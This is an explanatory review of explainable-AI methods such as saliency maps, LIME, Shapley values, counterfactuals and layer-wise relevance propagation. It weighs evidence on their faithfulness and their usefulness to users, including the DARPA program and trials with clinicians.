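# Has explainable AI delivered useful and trustworthy tools, or largely failed?

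## What explainable AI set out to do and how its main tools work

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to tell people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. It usually studies black box models, whose workings a person cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) applies the term both to functions too complicated for anyone to understand and to functions that a company keeps secret. Deep neural networks are an example of the first kind, and an example of the second is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. After a decade of heavy research, specialists still disagree about whether anyone should rely on XAI tools.

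### Why opaque models created a demand

Older AI programs could show the reasons for their conclusions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) reproduces a rule from MYCIN, an early medical program, that a doctor could read and object to: if the organism stains gram-negative and has a round shape, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*.

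Neural networks learn from examples and contain no explicit rules to print. In 2012 one of them won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) cited those figures but said researchers had little insight into how such networks did so well, so they had to improve the designs by trial and error.

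By 2015 and 2016 the worry had spread to medicine, courts and credit. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients had died less often in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Measuring the model's accuracy on past records could not reveal this problem. Lipton argues that people demand interpretability when a model's test score doesn't capture what they want from it in use.

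Governments added to the demand for explanations. In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, briefed bidders for an explainable AI program. The slides, Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe machine-learning models as "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand". The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) the same year. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, expected the regulation to require explanations of significant automated decisions by 2018. Wachter and colleagues replied that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation, so part of the demand rested on a contested reading of the law.

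### Explaining a model or building a readable one

The first of two ways to meet the demand is to use an inherently interpretable model, whose actual decision rule a person can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules. Lipton notes that Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, gave interpretability as a reason for training its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Interpretability depends on a model's size as much as its form, so a decision tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

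A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It appeals to people who already have an accurate model and do not want to replace it, but it may not match what the model computes. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches that computation. It is hardly an issue for an interpretable model, which is its own explanation. Rudin therefore wants interpretable models instead of explained black boxes wherever the stakes are high. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, says that review papers have "universally failed" to separate work on interpretable models from work on post hoc explanation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers also study networks after training, but they try to work out the algorithms a network uses from its weights and internal activity.

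### Four ways to produce an explanation

Many post hoc methods are feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its part in the output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of scores can add up to the same output, so every method needs a further principle to choose among them. A model with a thousand inputs, for example, needs a thousand scores but has only one output value to divide between them.

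**Saliency maps.** A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) described the basic method. It starts with a trained classifier, a photograph and a class, such as "dog". The network gives the photograph a score for "dog", and the method computes how fast that score would change if each pixel value alone rose slightly. These rates are together called the gradient, and one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes them all. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so it has three rates. The method ignores their signs and plots the largest on the map.

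The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues entered a localization contest by using them to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on image labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. But a gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. If a zebra's stripes have already pushed the "zebra" score to a plateau, slightly stronger stripes won't change it, and the map can leave the stripes dark even though the score would fall sharply without them. Lipton adds that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

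*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced **LIME**, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which tests the model on altered inputs instead of using calculus. It only needs to run the model, so it works on any classifier. To explain the label on an email, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the model on each. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using a limited number of words, and the words' weights in that sum are the explanation. For images, it greys out patches instead of deleting words.

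Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When a model gets right answers from an irrelevant cue in the data, researchers call it shortcut learning or Clever Hans behavior, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture.

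The method's inventors described two limits. If the model's behavior is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no simple weighted sum will be faithful to it. And an explanation based on image patches cannot show that a model calls a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia.

**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still lists them among the most popular approaches to explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the common software for estimating them. Begin with none of the features known, add them one at a time, and note how much the output moves as each arrives. The movement depends on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and average. In symbols,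 the credit for feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which the features in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

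This is the only division with four properties: the credits add up to the whole difference from the starting point, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that changes nothing gets no credit, and when two models are added together, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the two models. This is a strong result about how to divide a total, but it doesn't show that dividing a total gives people the explanation they wanted.

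The number of feature groups doubles with each added feature, and twenty features make more than a million groups, so SHAP usually estimates its values instead of calculating them exactly. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values that feature might have taken. Some of their estimators simplify this by assuming that features vary independently. When age and length of credit history rise together, the average then includes impossible cases, such as twenty-year-olds with thirty years of credit.

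**Counterfactual explanations.** A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues offer the example of an applicant whom a lender refuses at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. To find such a statement, the software holds the model fixed and searches over altered inputs *x′* for one that minimizes

$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

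The first term penalizes missing the desired output *y′*, and the second penalizes distance from the real input *x*. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Starting the search from several random points can yield different counterfactuals, which may help a person who cannot act on the first.

Which counterfactual a method finds depends heavily on how it measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction had a grade average of 8.4, which no student can have. Grade averages span a narrow range of numbers, so even an impossible change in them added little to the distance. When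 the distance took each feature's spread into account, the counterfactual had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. For Black students, some counterfactuals changed the race entry, which is good evidence that the network used race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether the network used race, because it includes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

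Concept-based explanation, another family of tools, measures how much a human idea matters to a whole class of outputs. For example, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses pictures of stripes to test how much "striped" influences a network's "zebra" score.

### One loan, several correct answers

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on whether they have a steady job and a clean repayment record. An applicant with neither scores 0, one with only the job scores 20, one with only the record scores 10, and one with both scores 70. The lender approves applicants who score at least 50.

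Consider an applicant who has both. With two features there are only two orders in which to add them:

| Order | Credit to the job | Credit to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Job first, then record | 20 | 50 |
| Record first, then job | 60 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 30 |

The Shapley values are 40 for the job and 30 for the record, which add up to the score of 70. When the features are instead removed one at a time, the score falls by 60 without the job (from 70 to 10) and by 50 without the record (from 70 to 20), for a total of 110. The total exceeds 70 because the model gives 40 of the points only when both features are present, so removing either one loses all 40. The removal test therefore counts those points twice, while the Shapley calculation splits them evenly between the two features.

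Both calculations are correct. An auditor can use the Shapley values to share out the 70 points, while the applicant can use the drops to see how many points losing the job would take away. LIME can give either pair of numbers or anything in between, depending on σ, a setting the applicant never hears about. If LIME weights all four combinations equally, its coefficients are 40 and 30. As σ shrinks and the nearest cases dominate, they approach 60 and 50.

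An applicant who has the job but not a clean record scores 20, and the lender refuses. The counterfactual is that a clean record would raise the score to 70. This is more practical advice than a list of credits, but it leaves out how the job affects the score. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) sorts the field's methods by the question each answers, but finds no consensus on how to achieve explainability.

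### Early warnings and two tests

Some researchers saw early that the field had not agreed on what it was trying to produce. Lipton found that papers used "interpretability" to mean several different things, including being able to step through a whole model by hand, understanding each of its parts, and getting a helpful explanation after the fact. He warned that developers who tune post hoc explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

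Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that researchers judged explanations by a standard close to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded tests have real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks, often with lay people, who might have to predict a model's output from its explanation. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and measure a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as the number of features in it. These tests are easier to run, but their results mean little until someone has shown that the proxy tracks what people can do with the explanation.

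In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to examine what people expect from an explanation. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they want one or two causes, not a complete list. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. They also treat explaining as a conversation in which the speaker allows for what the listener already believes. By these standards, a counterfactual is closer to an ordinary explanation than a chart of forty Shapley values, although neither can take part in a conversation.

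The dispute over explainable AI is about whether its explanations are faithful and whether they are useful, two tests that these warnings anticipated. An explanation is useful if people who receive it do their task better, or catch more of the model's mistakes, than people who see only the model's output. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. A complete printout of a network's weights, for example, is perfectly faithful but helps almost nobody. Rudin, Julius Adebayo and Marzyeh Ghassemi argue that the methods are unreliable or unhelpful, while Wojciech Samek, Andreas Holzinger and the managers of DARPA's program credit them with exposing real faults and founding a field. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), whose nearly fifty authors include Ghassemi, calls on researchers to stop offering post hoc explanations as grounds for users' trust and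 to have experts in each domain verify and certify what the models produce.

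## Do the explanations report what the model does?

Rudin gives three reasons not to rely on explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions. An explanation simpler than the model it describes must be wrong somewhere. A heat map shows which pixels a model relies on but not how it uses them. And when the data consist of meaningful features, an interpretable model can usually match the black box's accuracy. If all three are true, people who explain a black box instead of replacing it take a risk, usually without gaining any accuracy.

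### Does a simplification have to mislead?

Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model for some inputs. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

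An explanation can also give a false reason for a model's outputs even if it predicts them well. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a linear model could give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

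This argument is strongest against a stand-in that is supposed to reproduce the whole model, and weaker against narrower statements. In the loan example, the statement that the applicant's score falls by 50 points without the clean repayment record is incomplete but true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes the related argument, against Rudin, that explanations of single cases can complement an overall understanding of a model.

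Some philosophers accept that explanations distort the model but deny that this is a fault. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares them to idealized scientific models, which misdescribe their subject but still help people understand it. The ideal gas law, for instance, ignores the interactions between gas particles. At low pressure and high temperature, these interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so ignoring them shows what matters. Fleisher argues that LIME's weighted sum can similarly pick out the features that decided a case, even though it is a very different calculation from the network's.

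Other simplifications do harm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while deposits from farms spread much further. The 5 km limit saved computing time but put too much of the blame on farms, and the modelers' institute later had to drop it. By Sullivan's standard, an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She found that the leading feature attributions and counterfactual explanations often failed this standard. Fleisher's reply therefore refutes the claim that every simplified explanation misleads, but someone still has to check whether a given method gets the important features right.

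### Can a readable model replace the black box?

Rudin's alternative is attractive only if it sacrifices little accuracy. DARPA's call for bids included a chart showing that more accurate kinds of model were harder to explain, but Rudin points out that the chart did not come from data. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

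Her best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors.

COMPAS is an odd choice for this comparison, though, because Rudin herself says that experts designed it by hand and that people could probably follow it if the company published it. The comparison shows that the courts gained no accuracy from a secret model, but not that three rules can match a complicated model. For that, Rudin relies on the broader claim that simple methods like logistic regression usually do about as well as neural networks on properly prepared data in tables with meaningful columns, such as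 age or number of arrests.

A single pixel has no such meaning. Fleisher notes that many developers see a significant accuracy advantage for deep networks in visual recognition and translation. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in vision, but she thinks designers can build some kinds of interpretability into a vision model without losing those gains. Many image models, and large language models, have no known interpretable equivalent. People who use these models cannot follow Rudin's advice without giving up the models' abilities, so it matters to them whether post hoc explanations are faithful.

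### Heat maps of scrambled networks

Rudin illustrates her complaint about heat maps with a photograph of a dog. The map for the class "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither can explain why the network assigned one label rather than the other. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see this similarity.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. In their first test, they erased what a network had learned by replacing its trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the layer nearest the output, until the whole network was random. After each layer, they redrew the heat map and measured how similar it was to the original. If the map barely changes, it cannot help anyone find a fault in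 the model.

In the second test, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network on them. Their network learned to match the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, but on new images such a network does no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for this network and for one trained on the correct labels doesn't reflect any relationship between images and labels.

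Plain gradient maps and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had mixed results. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the photograph's bird in the map.

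The failed maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. An edge detector, a simple program with no model or training, produces very similar pictures.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of test images could explain the failures. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, but a map of a random network may well highlight it too. They therefore built tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the picture. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso when applied to the trained network and both halves when applied to a random one.

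Guided Backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned. But this doesn't help someone who uses it on an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, where its maps of a good network and a useless one may look alike. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it, but they conclude that the test is too weak to show which methods are better.

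Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect score on the weight test, because two random maps never resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they did so well. The team included Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller, who helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that scores poorly on the test. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

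Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a picture, the grass stays irrelevant however the layers above are changed. In a separate test, they blurred the patches that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. LRP and Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient. The researchers admit, though, that blurred images are unnatural and that other ways of altering the images would give different results.

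Their argument about scrambling applies only while the lower layers are intact, so it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same after every layer had been scrambled. They accept the weight test as a pass-or-fail check of whether a map responds to the model, and object only to ranking methods by their scores on it. Treated as pass-or-fail, the 2018 result is still a reason not to trust a map just because it looks right.

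Researchers in language processing had a similar dispute over attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each word in a text. Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the model's own weights aren't a false explanation just because other explanations are possible.

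### What a Shapley value cannot tell an applicant

Shapley values divide up a total, but people often want to know what would happen if a feature changed.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives one applicant a score of 50, and the average score over all applicants is 40. Because income is the only feature, its Shapley value is the whole difference, 10. Near this applicant's income, the score could rise with income in one such model and fall in another. Both models can still have an average of 40, because the average also depends on people with very different incomes. The Shapley value is 10 in both cases, so the applicant can't use it to tell whether earning more would raise the score.

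*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every feature attribution method that shares two properties of Shapley values. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which is a set of comparison cases. Second, if the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients also has both properties.

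The theorem also requires that some of the baseline lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the model belong to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way far from it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

A rule might use only a feature's scores to decide between two possible behaviors, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Any such rule has one guaranteed rate of right answers when the output rises and another when it falls. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

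A guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, but the networks people train in practice might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

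People do interpret the scores in the way the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results, a conclusion that doesn't follow from the values.

The scores do, however, show how a linear model behaves, and a gradient correctly predicts the effect of a very small change. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs to find out. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels. If the model's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence on the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is practical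 for checking a particular suspicion but not for searching a whole photograph.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable. If income and savings rise together, a lender that retrains its model may get an equally accurate one that relies on savings instead of income. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so an applicant may get a different main reason for the lender's decision even though nothing about the applicant has changed.

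All these failures can happen when everyone is honest, but developers can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's bias.

### The horse classifier and the shortcuts nobody suspected

The developers of these methods point to faults in models that the methods have helped them find. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen, Samek, Müller and colleagues, 2019) used LRP on an image classifier that was very good at recognizing horses. For some pictures, the heat maps highlighted the lower left corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there that gave the source of the photograph. Researchers had used this collection of 9,963 images for years without noticing the tags.

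The team then tested the explanation by changing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's confidence in its answer fell a lot, while a deep network trained for the same task was almost unaffected. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Looking through heat maps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also wrote software to group similar maps across a whole dataset. It divided the horse decisions into four groups, two of which relied on the tag. It also revealed that the deep network recognized some airplanes by the padding that made their pictures square, which was usually plain blue like the sky. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

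*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to models that learn without labels for a particular task. Faults in these models can spread because developers build many other systems on top of them. One COVID-19 classifier built on such a model was 88.6% accurate on chest X-rays from two sources, but on the more varied source it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who did not have the disease. An extension of LRP showed that the underlying model treated COVID-19 X-rays as similar because they had text printed on them. Anyone who knew each X-ray's source could have found the high error rate without an explanation, but the explanation did not need that information and gave a likely cause.

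In another case from Kauffmann and colleagues, a simple model for spotting manufacturing defects relied on fine detail in the background of its images. The model missed 4% of defects in testing, but 26% after an improvement in how the software resized the images. Kauffmann and colleagues describe their work as the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every defect-spotting model it examined.

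A list of successes can't show how many shortcuts the same tools miss. To measure that, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the images of one class. They kept the models that had clearly learned the shortcut. Adding the shortcut to an image from another class made these models assign the image to the linked class more than 85% of the time.

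When the tag was in the picture and the researchers knew to look for it, heat maps usually marked it. They did badly with the blur even when the researchers knew to look for it. On pictures without the tag or stripe, the maps of faulty models did not clearly show that anything was wrong. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that ignored it, which is why the horse team needed its cut-and-paste experiments.

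The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Among people not warned about shortcuts, the faulty model's median rating was 3 out of 5 with explanations and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations raised some doubt, but no method led these people to clearly reject the model. When the researchers warned people about shortcuts, only the group using the concept-based method of Kim and colleagues rejected it.

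Part of this test was very demanding, since a heat map cannot mark a tag that isn't in the picture. The horse team searched a dataset where the tag was common. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test LRP or the software that groups heat maps, which had found the airplane shortcut before anyone suspected it. The two sets of results are compatible, since specialists who search a whole dataset can find visible shortcuts they did not expect, while a person who looks at a few heat maps may well miss them.

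Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, used a classifier instead of people to detect planted shortcuts from explanations. For each shortcut, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the rest. On simple images of shapes, it classified 72% to 83% of the remaining models correctly from their heat maps, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps therefore contain information about shortcuts that people often cannot see. But the classifier had trained on examples of the same shortcut, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault does not have.

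## Do the explanations help the people who use them?

Engineers who search a whole dataset can use explanations to find a model's shortcuts, but most people who rely on a model see one output at a time and have to decide whether to act on it. DARPA designed its explainable AI program for these users. The program's managers and evaluator, writing in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021, gave the example of an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a system has recommended an activity for investigation. They wanted such users to understand and manage AI systems and to trust them appropriately, which includes distrusting a system when it is wrong.

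### What DARPA learned from 12,700 participants

The program ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explanation techniques, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. About 12,700 people took part in user studies. About 10,800 of them did so on their own, for instance on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900.

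Matt Turek, who managed the program from 2019, summarized the results in a set of slides (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make people do worse.

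Some of the program's successes in explanation research did not require anyone to read an explanation. One technique checks whether a classifier is using the same kind of evidence in a new picture as it did in training, and uses the result to correct the classifier's first answer. It raised accuracy on pictures of birds from 82.3% to 85.0%. In another study, radiologists saw examples that showed how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at telling whether the lung had collapsed, so understanding a model does not guarantee a better diagnosis.

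The managers and evaluator acknowledged that DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems but let them work on a wide range of problems instead, which made their techniques hard to compare. They also acknowledged that the psychology team could not produce the computational model of explanation DARPA had asked for. The retrospective concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that researchers still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works. It credited the program with laying a foundation. Neither the retrospective nor Turek gave the average benefit to users.

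### The dispute over individual patients

In medicine, critics and defenders of explainable AI disagree about whether an explanation can help a doctor make a decision about an individual patient. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current methods are unlikely to help with such decisions.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, apply Rudin's complaint about heat maps to skin cancer. The map for a melanoma diagnosis might highlight the lower left of the mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume the model relied on it, but she cannot be sure. If she finds nothing suspicious there, she cannot tell why the model diagnosed melanoma.

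Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers validate their models rigorously, both on new patients from the original source and on patients from elsewhere. They caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. But validation would not have exposed the flaw in the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk if the other hospitals also treated those patients aggressively.

Andreas Holzinger, who works on AI in medicine, sets a more demanding standard. He and his colleagues argued in 2019 that doctors need to understand causes, and they used "causability" to mean how well an explanation gives a particular person that understanding. Current methods rarely meet this standard because they describe the model rather than the disease. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not that the extra treatment asthma patients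 received was the reason.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that explanations are generally not evidence about causes, but answer seven criticisms of explainable AI. They argue that the criticism about individual patients applies mostly to images, because a pixel has no meaning of its own. Each feature in a health record has a clear meaning, so if an explanation highlights a patient's body mass index and glucose, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense, weigh it against other tests and reject the prediction if necessary.

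This answer addresses the objection that individual pixels are meaningless, but not the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which also applies to a Shapley value for glucose.

Cinà and colleagues are more persuasive on validation. They think a model can be both tested and explained. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients, so explanations are useful if they let developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. Critics point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because people using a complex device have to understand how it can fail. Like Rudin, they would use a simple, readable model wherever possible.

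They concede much of the other four criticisms: explanations can be wrong, people misread them, nobody has an objective measure of a good one, and no technique suits every user. They propose better methods and training. They note that many researchers misuse p-values, and that this is not a good argument for abandoning significance tests. The comparison shows that misuse alone isn't a reason to reject a tool, but hospitals still need evidence from trials that explanations do some good.

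### Trials with dermatologists and radiologists

A trial of explanations is fair only if the comparison group also sees the model's answer. Otherwise the explanation gets the credit for help that came from the answer.

Chanda and colleagues made the fair comparison in 2024, with 116 clinicians who diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles. The model looked for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. Its explanations named the features and outlined them on the image. This made the model much closer to a readable rule than an ordinary network with a heat map is.

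The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a person gets right. Clinicians scored 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the model's answer and 73.2% with the answer and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the model slightly more often when they saw explanations. When the model was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though that could be chance.

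A second trial had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested 76 dermatologists with a more accurate model that showed only its most confident explanation. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the model's answer alone to 82.7% with the explanation added. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

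Every dermatologist diagnosed the same 16 images twice, first without explanations and then with them, so practice or a second look may account for part of the gain. The researchers respond that physicians are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before, but people can get better at a task without remembering specific images. Among the 25 dermatologists tested in the more controlled setting, with a dedicated eye-tracking device, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant, though the group was small.

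The 2025 model also predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs, so the diagnosis no longer has to depend on the features, whereas the 2024 model derived its diagnosis from them. Although the gain was larger with the newer model, there is therefore less reason to believe that its explanations show how it reached the diagnosis.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanations in ordinary prose. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4, by then an old language model, in one of three forms:

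- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points). But they also got better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75% when asked only for a diagnosis.

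Spitzer and colleagues checked how much this mattered. The advantage remained after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, but it disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this check removes the cases in which the advice could have made the most difference. It also leaves less data, so the result doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect.

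The researchers think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 80% of the time with the list, 30.6% with the bare diagnosis and 30.4% with the reasoning.

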